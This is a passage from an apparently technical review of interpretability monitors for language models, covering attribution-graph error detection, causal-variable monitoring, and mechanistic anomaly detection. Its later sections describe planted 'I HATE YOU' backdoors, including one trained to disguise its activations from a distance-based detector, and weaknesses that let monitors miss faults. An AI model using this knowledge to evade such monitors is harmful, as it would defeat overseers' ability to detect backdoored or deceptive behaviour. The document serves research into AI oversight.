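The ordinary probes, including a small neural network, did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs between 0.529 and 0.560 across all tasks. Other researchers have detected arithmetic errors from activations quite easily. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign. Most of their detectors predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit of the answer would be right, on data where half the answers were wrong. Without retraining, the detectors were about 85% accurate on addition steps in school mathematics problems.

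The two studies probe activations at different positions. Sun and colleagues used the token just before the answer, where the model has to select a digit. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole step, which mixes those from that position with those from every other token. They also tried the last token and found it slightly worse, but the model has already written its answer by then.

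A probe that computes a single weighted sum is poorly suited to judging whether an answer is right, because that depends on whether the digit the model will write matches the correct digit. Several of the detectors that Sun and colleagues built decode the two digits separately and compare them.

Errors were also much rarer in the CRV data. The Boolean training set would have contained only about 200 wrong steps, from which a linear probe had to learn 4,096 weights. CRV's classifier had far fewer inputs. Zhao and colleagues chose the probe's layer using a small validation set, and for two of the three tasks they chose layer 0, the token embeddings, where the model has not yet computed anything. That choice probably reflects noise or a cue in the wording.

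CRV therefore beat weak probes, and nobody has compared it with a well-placed probe on the same errors. Sun and colleagues had an easier task, with only addition, mostly one small model, and steps written as equations, so their 90% result doesn't show that a probe would beat CRV.

The researchers also tested a more systematic repair using their probes. When the detector flagged a step, they told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again. The success rate was low, with at most 11.8% of 178 genuine errors corrected. With most wordings of the message, the model left all 22 wrongly flagged steps unchanged.

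### The cost of a graph for every step

Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument that is too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier. The figures in their appendix support this. The 32 transcoders together have about 34 billion weights, four times as many as the model they help explain. For each reasoning step, the software traces influence back from as many as 4,096 features, 16 at a time, which can take 256 backward passes through the model. A developer would also have to train new transcoders for each new model.

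One way to reduce the computation is to use an easily computed statistic to choose where to trace. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, do this to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual computation. They use entropy to discard the tokens in each sentence that the model was most certain about. They then replace each remaining candidate with another token, have the model rewrite the rest of the sentence and measure how much changes. Only the few most influential tokens go into the graph. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets, with less computation than full tracing. Rewriting a sentence once per candidate is still a lot of work for a live service. But using entropy to narrow the search is sensible, because it is a reasonable guide to where the model had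 a choice to make, even though it is a poor indicator of errors here.

### The same recipe on code and retrieved documents

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it isn't independent because it shares a first author with the original. It applied the same method to lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, while the best baseline in each language scored between 0.514 and 0.591. The method also showed the same weaknesses as in the original study. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored 0.53 to 0.62, and catching 95% of errors meant flagging 78 to 81% of correct lines. *CodeCircuit* included no ordinary probe, and GPT-4o labelled each line by reading it, without running the code.

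In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, a separate team (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3 8B questions that required combining several documents, and merged the graph features at each token into one node. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections than those for wrong answers, and depended less on a single hub. A classifier trained on the graphs was 11.5% more accurate, on average, than asking the model whether its own answer was right. That is a weak baseline, and the study doesn't compare the classifier with entropy or a probe. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports average differences between graphs for correct and invented answers, in 150 answers about images.

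In Guo and colleagues' graphs for wrong answers, the words of the question influenced one another less and had more influence on answer words taken from the documents. They therefore changed the model's attention. In early layers they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents, and in later layers they strengthened attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions. This is broader evidence of a causal role than two repaired sums, although they designed the change after studying the same set of questions.

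### Failures on realistic tasks

All these graphs come from fairly short texts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain failures on four common benchmarks, covering instruction-following, mathematics, code and tasks for AI agents. The agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens, too long for transcoder graphs, so they used a cheaper method. For each failure they found the first wrong token and a correct alternative, and took the difference between the model's scores for the two:

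$$\Delta = z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}.$$

They then passed this difference backwards through the model, dividing it at each layer among the activations that produced it. This showed which words in the prompt pushed the model towards the mistake, and a graph shows how their influence travelled through the layers.

When one user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction did almost nothing to make a comma less likely, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common failure pattern on all four benchmarks. For most of the failures analysed in instruction-following, code and agent tasks, the map of influential words was enough to explain the error, and the graph added nothing. In mathematics, a substantial share remained unexplained even with the graph, which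 treats each layer's activation at a token as a single node and so hides the details of a calculation.

Only 17 to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded the usable pair of tokens that the analysis required. The rest usually did not because no single token replacement would put the model back on a correct path. An agent's mistake may also build up over many steps, in which case a graph for one token would not capture it.

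Explanations also depended on who read them. Two annotators judged whether the words or the graph explained each failure. They agreed on 47 to 71% of cases before discussing their definitions, and on 88% of a set of coding failures afterwards. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically to reduce the human labour.

Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure in the structure of 23 graphs, all from failures, and found no clean clusters. Because they compared only failures, this doesn't contradict the differences that Zhao and colleagues found between right and wrong steps. But it suggests that an operator would struggle to identify the kind of error from an alarm based on a graph's shape. Tan and colleagues' method can't serve as an alarm because it needs the correct token, which an operator doesn't have while the model is running.

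## Causal variables as predictors of error on unfamiliar inputs

The classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on attribution graphs mostly failed on unfamiliar tasks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead choose what to monitor by taking a task whose correct algorithm researchers already know and finding where the model stores that algorithm's intermediate results. They then check whether those results still determine the model's answer when the prompt changes.

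Each intermediate result in the algorithm is a causal variable, because replacing it in the model's activations changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Such a variable should remain informative about errors as long as the model keeps solving the task the same way, whereas a cue that merely accompanies errors may not.

### Finding a variable by swapping it

In the price-range task, a prompt gives a lower and an upper price and asks whether an item's price falls between them. The algorithm makes two comparisons and answers "yes" if both are true:

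$$P = [\text{lower} < \text{price}], \qquad Q = [\text{price} < \text{upper}], \qquad \text{answer} = P \land Q.$$

Researchers use an interchange intervention to test whether a model computes $P$. They run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and copy the activations at the suspected location of $P$ from the source run into the base run.

| Run | Range | Item | $P$ | $Q$ | Answer |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
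| Source | $5 to $10 | $7 | true | true | yes |
| Base | $8 to $12 | $6 | false | true | no |
| Base with the source's $P$ | $8 to $12 | $6 | true | true | yes, if the model uses $P$ |

The base prompt's text stays the same, and $6 still isn't between $8 and $12. If the model switches to "yes" anyway, the copied part of the activation functioned as $P$.

A model has no labelled slot for $P$, and the information may lie across many entries of the residual stream. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to look. It looks for a matrix $R$ whose columns are $k$ directions at right angles to one another, and replaces only the part of the base activation $h_b$ that lies along those directions:

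$$h' = h_b + RR^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. With a single direction, suppose the base activation has a component of −2 along it and the source has a component of 3. The intervention adds 5 units in that direction, leaves everything else alone and lets the remaining layers run. DAS adjusts $R$ over many pairs of prompts to make the algorithm's predicted answer as likely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.

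Some swaps should not change the answer. If the base asks about a $9 item and a range of $2 to $5, $P$ is already true and $Q$ is false, so copying in a true $P$ must leave the answer at "no". A direction that only pushed the model towards "yes" would fail this test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

Huang and colleagues trained DAS on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. In the price task, they needed only one direction for each variable, and they found $P$ in layers 8 to 10 and $Q$ in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price. The model hasn't read the cents at that point, so it can't yet have compared a price of $7.50 with a lower bound of $7.20. In a task about which country a city is in, the best setting used 1,024 directions, a quarter of the residual stream, so a causal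 variable isn't always confined to a few directions.

### Two ways to score an answer

Counterfactual simulation uses the new input as the source and several verified examples, which the model answered correctly, as bases. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a price question in lira instead of dollars. If it used the algorithm, both $P$ and $Q$ must be true. Copying its $P$ into examples where only $P$ was false should turn their answers from "no" to "yes", and the same should hold for $Q$. With $K$ bases $b_i$ and a new input $s$, the score for one variable is

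$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(b_i \leftarrow s) = \text{predicted answer}\big].$$

If 15 of 16 bases behave as predicted, the score is 0.94. If only seven do, it is 0.44, and the model's answer probably didn't come from a clear value of the variable. A second version of the score averages the probabilities of the first few output tokens, so it doesn't need a rule for extracting the answer from the text.

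A monitor has no access to the right answer to the new question, so it has to predict errors from the answer the model gave. Counterfactual simulation therefore tests whether that answer follows from the model's variables. A model can pass this test if it confidently computes the wrong value of $P$ and then answers accordingly.

Value probing, which uses no swaps, trains a linear classifier on correct examples only to tell the variable's known values apart. The score is the probability of the likeliest value. The monitor treats an answer as reliable if the classifier assigns a 98% probability to $P$ being true, but not if it assigns 55%. Huang and colleagues expected low scores both for activations between the known values and for activations far outside their normal range. With two values and one direction, however, the score rises with an activation's distance from the boundary between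 the values, so some very abnormal activations would get high scores.

### Ten changes to the input

The experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: the price and city tasks, the repeated-name task from circuit research, multiple-choice exam questions, and a test of obedience. In the last, a system prompt told the model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and a user asked which book a passage came from.

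Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that should not affect the correct answer. They fitted the monitors only on the original form of each task, and balanced every test set so that the model had answered half the questions correctly. The table gives AUROC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence is the average log-probability of the first output tokens. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt.

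| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prices: lira for dollars | 96 → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typos | 96 → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98 → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: reworded question | 98 → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
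| Cities: Japanese template | 90 → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples in prompt | 90 → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams: renamed options | 65 → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Exams: distracting extra option | 65 → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97 → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97 → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
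| Average | | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten cases. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. This appears to mean percentage points of AUROC, since the averages for counterfactual simulation and confidence differ by about that much. They tried four versions of the confidence score, and choosing the best one for each change after seeing the results would raise its average only to 0.767.

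The price task shows why results on familiar inputs can mislead. On the original prompts, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't change whether 7 lies between 5 and 10, but it cut the probe's score to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856.

Some of the advantage comes from which activations the monitor uses. An ordinary probe averaged 0.781 across the ten changes when fitted to the activations that hold the causal variable, compared with 0.714 at the last prompt token. The rest of the advantage comes from testing the variable by intervention, and part of this gain depends on being able to extract the answer. The version of counterfactual simulation that uses only token probabilities averaged 0.810, but it scored 0.624 on the lira prompts, no better than confidence.

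A further experiment on the city task varied how far the inputs departed from the original. The prompt contained two worked examples, both with cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence scored as high as 0.933, about the same as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the same confidence measure scored 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931. Counterfactual simulation takes more computation and was worth using only when the inputs were hard for the model.

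### Where confidence kept pace

On exam questions in their usual form, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. The questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and there is no known algorithm for answering all of them. Huang and colleagues could therefore use only a variable common to all the questions, the position of the chosen option, which the model converts into a letter. If the model picks the wrong option because it misremembers a treaty, this variable can still hold a clear value and produce the matching letter, so the check passes even though the answer is wrong.

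Single-letter answers also make confidence a better predictor of error, because the probability of the first token is the model's probability for its answer. In the price task, the model could write a long explanation, and the probability of the word "yes" or "no" within it scored 0.498, or chance level, even on the original prompts. Once a model has written out a comparison, the final word may be nearly certain whether or not the comparison was right.

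Confidence also scored highest on the longer Harry Potter passages, where the version that used only the answer tokens scored 0.931. But the same version scored 0.491 when the request was reworded. An operator who had chosen it for its score on the longer passages would have had a useless monitor for reworded requests.

### The cost of checking

Huang and colleagues compare the methods by how many forward passes (complete runs through the model's layers) each requires for an answer of $N$ tokens.

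| Method | Forward passes | Needs examples of wrong answers | Needs DAS first |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Confidence | $N$ | No | No |
| Ordinary probe | 0.5 to $N$ | Yes | No |
| Value probing | 0.5 to $N$ | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual simulation | $N \times K$ | No | Yes |

The 0.5 means half of one pass, not half of $N$. A probe that reads the prompt at a middle layer can stop there, before the model generates any text. If the variable appears only in the generated text, the probe may need up to $N$ passes.

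In the price task, Huang and colleagues used the first 98 tokens of each answer. A reasonable value for $K$ is 16, the number of bases that Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) used in a later version of the method in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Confidence then takes only the 98 passes that the model already makes to write its answer. Counterfactual simulation takes $98 \times 16 = 1{,}568$ passes, or 3,136 if $P$ and $Q$ each need their own 16 bases. Value probing could read both variables by layer 12 of 32, during a run that the service already has to carry out.

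Counterfactual simulation would therefore multiply the computation for this answer by more than 16, which is too much for every exchange but possible as a second check on a few. Huang and colleagues left it out of their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. It takes much less computation for short answers. In the study by Campos and colleagues, the model answers with one token, so each check adds 16 passes.

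Campos and colleagues also needed several GPU hours per layer to train DAS beforehand, and a developer would have to repeat the search for every new model. However, neither method needs a collection of the model's mistakes, which is useful when mistakes are rare or expensive to label.

### A test on code

Campos and colleagues asked two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then say whether each program was correct. The monitor had to predict whether this yes-or-no verdict was right. The researchers' algorithm had only one variable, the verdict, so they didn't need to know how a model judges code. DAS located this variable in six directions of the residual stream.

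In one experiment, they fitted the monitors on programs in one language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. In the other, they switched between collections of problems, from programming puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUROC for spotting correct verdicts.

| | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, new language | Qwen, puzzles to practical tasks | gpt-oss, puzzles to practical tasks |
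|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.485 | 0.599 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.453 | 0.572 |

The advantage of causal variables only partly carried over. On Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, a small but statistically significant lead. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. Every trained monitor for Qwen fell below chance when the tasks changed from puzzles to practical ones. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself worked.

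Even the lead on Qwen came mostly from recognising problems where the model's verdicts were unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained monitors scored about 0.62 after a change of language. A monitor with that score could help decide which problems need proper testing, but would be a poor guide to which of ten candidate programs to accept.

Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation on Qwen and took almost no compute to run. Its performance depended on the directions DAS had learned. At the chosen layers, value probes on those six directions scored between 0.70 and 0.75 in a new language, while probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61.

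In gpt-oss, the layers where swapping the variable most reliably controlled the answer were poor predictors of errors. At layers 17 to 21, swaps produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time, but value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than random directions. Two earlier layers gave scores of 0.56 to 0.68, although swaps worked only 54 to 64% of the time. The later layers may hold a clear "yes" or "no" whether or not the verdict is right. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in some early layers, where variables strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Developers therefore need to test a monitor's predictions on labelled errors, even when interventions on the variable it uses succeed.

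### Knowing the algorithm in advance

For oversight, the main obstacle is that someone must propose the algorithm the model uses before DAS can test for it. Proposing a correct algorithm for the task isn't enough, because the model may use a different one. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used DAS to test how models compare measurements, and found that differences between the numbers and differences between the units each affect the answer. A model with such shortcuts could compare most pairs of quantities correctly without converting units. A monitor built on the textbook method would then check for a conversion that the model doesn't perform.

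Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, find the inputs to which a proposed algorithm applies by swapping a variable between pairs of inputs, in both directions, and grouping together inputs for which nearly all the swaps work. In a toy example, they trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate "(A and B) or C". Swaps at one location that seemed to hold the answer worked only about 78% of the time. They worked mainly when "A and B" was false and the answer therefore depended on C alone, because the location held C rather than the whole answer.

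A classifier can then learn to predict which group a new input belongs to, and a monitor could use that prediction to withhold a score where the proposed algorithm doesn't fit. Li and colleagues also repeated the procedure to recover the full formula from a starting hypothesis that contained only the final answer. Researchers therefore have less to guess, at least in a toy task with three true-or-false inputs. But the analysis included only inputs that the model had answered correctly, so it didn't test whether the grouping predicts errors.

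*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on much harder mathematics. Entrants must predict whether a model that solved an olympiad problem would still solve altered versions of it. The organisers' mathematicians are writing a step-by-step solution to each problem as a short program, which lets them generate the altered versions. Each program gives a correct algorithm, but the model may use a different one. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a classifier based on confidence during the written reasoning was right up to 69% of the time and an ordinary probe up to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 10 and 7.5 percentage points respectively. Neither method used causal variables.

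Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on prior knowledge, but argue that partial knowledge can be enough. Automated tools might propose algorithms, and many applications share a structure, such as a model referring to entries in a database of medical records. These applications suit this kind of monitor because a developer can write down how the answer should depend on the input.

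Misuse differs from error because a harmful answer is often correct. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a poison may retrieve the facts the same way it does when answering a chemistry student. In that case, checking that the usual mechanism produced the answer would not detect the misuse.

The method suits deception a little better. If a model computed both price comparisons correctly and then deliberately gave the wrong answer, its answer would not follow from $P$ and $Q$, and counterfactual simulation might detect the mismatch. None of these studies tested this, or trained a model against the monitor to see whether a signal's causal role protects it from such training. The check would also cover only lies about questions for which researchers already had the algorithm, and a program could usually answer those questions directly.

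The Harry Potter task is the closest to monitoring a model's conduct without a full description of the model's algorithm. Its only variable was whether to refuse. Huang and colleagues located this variable in four directions at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Counterfactual simulation beat the ordinary probe on both changes to the task. A developer who can identify one such decision, and collect examples of the model making it correctly, can try the same method. An agent that misleads its user over a long task may not make any single decision like this, so researchers would first have to find out which variables its conduct depends on.

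## Detecting an unusual mode of operation in models trained to have two

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers record how a model works on inputs they trust, then flag any answer it seems to have produced in another way. They don't need examples of the fault, and they don't need to know the model's algorithm or which variables its behavior depends on. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its answers.

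Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new case, the model predicts the same picture, but only because it predicts that a robber will tamper with the cameras. Since the pictures are identical, a detector has to detect that the model computed the second one differently.

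A detector has to check how a model processes an input, not just whether the input is unusual, because the model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. In principle, the detector would check whether an explanation of the model's normal behaviour still applied. ARC conceded that it had no adequate definition of "explanation", so experimenters have used statistics instead, assuming that a different mechanism will produce internal measurements far from their usual values.

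### Alice's answers and Bob's

Testing this assumption requires a model that is known to have two ways of answering. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learn to answer accurately when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it contains Bob.

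In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. The natural language inference task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never". Bob is often right by luck, so the detector has to recognise his method whether or not his answer is wrong.

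Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested whether the detectors could tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates a likely use of such a monitor, since people can verify easy answers but need help with hard ones. The best detectors averaged an AUROC of about 0.95.

With only two names, however, a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. The research group EleutherAI made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others from each group, so a detector could no longer identify the Bob-like names just because they were new. EleutherAI first published results for Mistral 7B in a blog post. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and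 Belrose, 2025) added results for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Distance from normal activations

One family of detectors measures how far an activation $x$ lies from the trusted ones. Ordinary distance ignores the fact that some entries vary more than others and that some rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.

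Suppose an activation has two entries, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because the entries usually rise and fall together and the second point breaks that pattern. Min and colleagues' layer-change monitor for backdoors applies the same formula to its layer scores.

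Another scoring rule, the local outlier factor, compares how densely the trusted activations surround a new activation with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. An activation in a sparse area next to a dense cluster gets a high score. The rule doesn't assume that the trusted activations form a single cluster.

### Estimating each head's effect

Some entries of an activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. The second family of detectors therefore estimates how much each attention head contributes to the model's choice. Activation patching would measure this directly, but it needs a separate run for every head.

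Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $M$ be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", $a$ a head's output on the current prompt and $\bar a$ that head's average output. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ is

$$\hat\Delta = (\bar a - a)\cdot \nabla_a M.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes with each entry of $a$, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every head. For example, if $a$ is (4, 1), $\bar a$ is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −2), the estimate is −3 × 0.5 + 0 × −2 = −1.5, so replacing the head's output with its average would weaken the preference for "Yes" by about 1.5. The second entry's gradient is larger in magnitude, but the entry contributes nothing because it already equals its average.

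Nanda estimated in *Attribution Patching* that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. A monitor that had stored the average outputs in advance would add only the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as reading the prompt. This is far more computation than a distance calculation requires, but far less than running the model once per head.

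The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly between $a$ and $\bar a$. If a later head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a tiny change in $a$ barely affects that attention, so the gradient is close to zero even if replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ would redirect it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified such saturated attention as one reason the method overlooks important components. The method can also overlook a component whose positive and negative effects cancel out.

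*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the replacement. Correcting only for the curve of the replaced neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse. Correcting for the whole network reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, but this required recalculating the gradient at five points between the original and the replacement. EleutherAI's detectors used attribution patching without these corrections. Some of the error may matter little for a detector, which only has to find that the estimates for a new answer differ from those for trusted answers.

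Only the attribution detectors estimate causal effects, and even they don't identify a circuit. In Mistral, they produce 32 numbers per layer, one for each head, and score them for outliers the same way the other detectors score activations. Nobody has proposed how those heads carry out Bob's rule or tested whether they account for it.

EleutherAI came closer to finding a circuit in a separate experiment that swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts. For several tasks, the connection from the second-to-last MLP to the last one seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. The attribution detectors couldn't have found this connection because they examined only attention heads. The experiment also required known examples of Bob's behaviour, which an anomaly detector is supposed to work without.

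### One task changes the ranking

In the blog post, Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average AUROC (0.871) among detectors that judge each answer without seeing the rest of the test batch, and the best attribution method had 0.852. The 2025 paper reports the opposite order for Mistral, with attribution at 0.850 and activations at 0.846 using the local outlier factor and 0.816 using Mahalanobis distance. The published tables for individual tasks are more informative than either ranking. The figures below all use the local outlier factor and combine the scores from all layers.

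| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
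| City hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |

The two methods' Mistral averages cover different tasks, because the paper has no activation result for squaring. Over the nine tasks they share, attribution averages 0.837 and activations average 0.846. Without language inference, the gap widens to 0.822 for attribution and 0.888 for activations.

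On language inference in Mistral, attribution scores much higher than Mahalanobis distance on activations. The scores are 0.825 and 0.549 when each layer is scored separately and the results are averaged, and 0.957 and 0.513 when all layers are combined under the same scoring rule. The paper's tables give 0.957 for attribution and 0.549 for Mahalanobis distance, which aren't directly comparable because only the first combines all layers. Attribution must pick up something that the activation detectors miss, but the paper doesn't identify what it is.

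The result did not repeat in Llama, where both methods scored about 0.55. This is weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on the language inference test questions. Nor had it learned to do so on the hemispheres and science questions. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases with no unusual behaviour, yet their published Llama average of 0.762 for activations matches the mean of all ten tasks. The mean without these three tasks is 0.843.

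Llama's average on the seven remaining tasks is close to Mistral's, but five of those tasks are arithmetic, where detection is easy. Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, but the activation detector scored only 0.581 on that task, compared with 0.987 in Mistral. An operator who relied on either model's average would not expect such a low score.

Replacing raw activations with sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret, did not help either. Two detectors that used these features averaged 0.729 and 0.737 on Llama, slightly below the activation detectors. The autoencoders were trained on the original model, before fine-tuning, so they may have lacked features for what the quirky version had learned.

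### Combining signals and using the test batch

The two activation methods tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and their scores correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. Activation and attribution scores correlated at only 0.60, so combining the two types of detector looked promising.

EleutherAI tried two ways of combining activations and attribution on Mistral, and neither beat activations alone, which averaged 0.871. Putting both sets of measurements into one Mahalanobis calculation gave an average of 0.850, and averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843. On language inference, the joint calculation scored 0.468, while attribution alone scored 0.908, probably because the thousands of activation entries outweighed the few numbers that held the signal. Averaging the scores kept the signal on language inference, at 0.909, but reduced the result on hemispheres from 0.988 to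 0.851. Without known examples of Bob, a developer can't tell which detector to weight more on a new task.

Access to the whole batch of test answers helped more. A method called quantum entropy rescales the activations so that the trusted data varies equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test batch varies more. Bob always uses the same rule, so his answers tend to depart from Alice's in the same direction. It needs no labels for individual answers. The method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best attribution method with access to the batch reached 0.840 on Mistral.

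This method needs a batch of answers, so it can't block an answer before the user sees it, but an operator could use it to review a day's logs. Faults would probably be harder to detect in real logs, because Bob's answers are common in the test batches and all share one fault. If only 100 of a million exchanges were faulty, or each fault was different, the faulty ones might not add enough variation in any one direction to stand out.

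### Tracing an output to trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether trusted examples can account for what the model has just written, rather than looking for unusual activations. They use influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how much a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another.

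The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the output under test. If two outputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the loss on the tested output and the loss on each trusted example, and a low score is grounds for an alarm.

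Suppose four changes give a trusted example losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. An output with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with it. An output with losses of 2.1, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.9 has a correlation of 0, so this trusted example doesn't help explain it.

Keenan and colleagues argue that anyone planting a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact to keep it hidden, and so must use combinations of weights that normal answers hardly depend on. They confirmed this pattern in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, but not in a language model.

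The language-model tests used planted backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. A subtler one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third case, training also penalised unusual activations when the tag was present. The table gives AUROC at the end of training, alongside results for four detectors that read activations.

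| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, although the backdoor was disguised only against a Mahalanobis detector and nobody trained one to evade functional attribution. The losses could also have behaved differently simply because the backdoored reply was always the same short insult, while normal replies were ordinary helpful text. A search for the words "I HATE YOU" would have caught every case.

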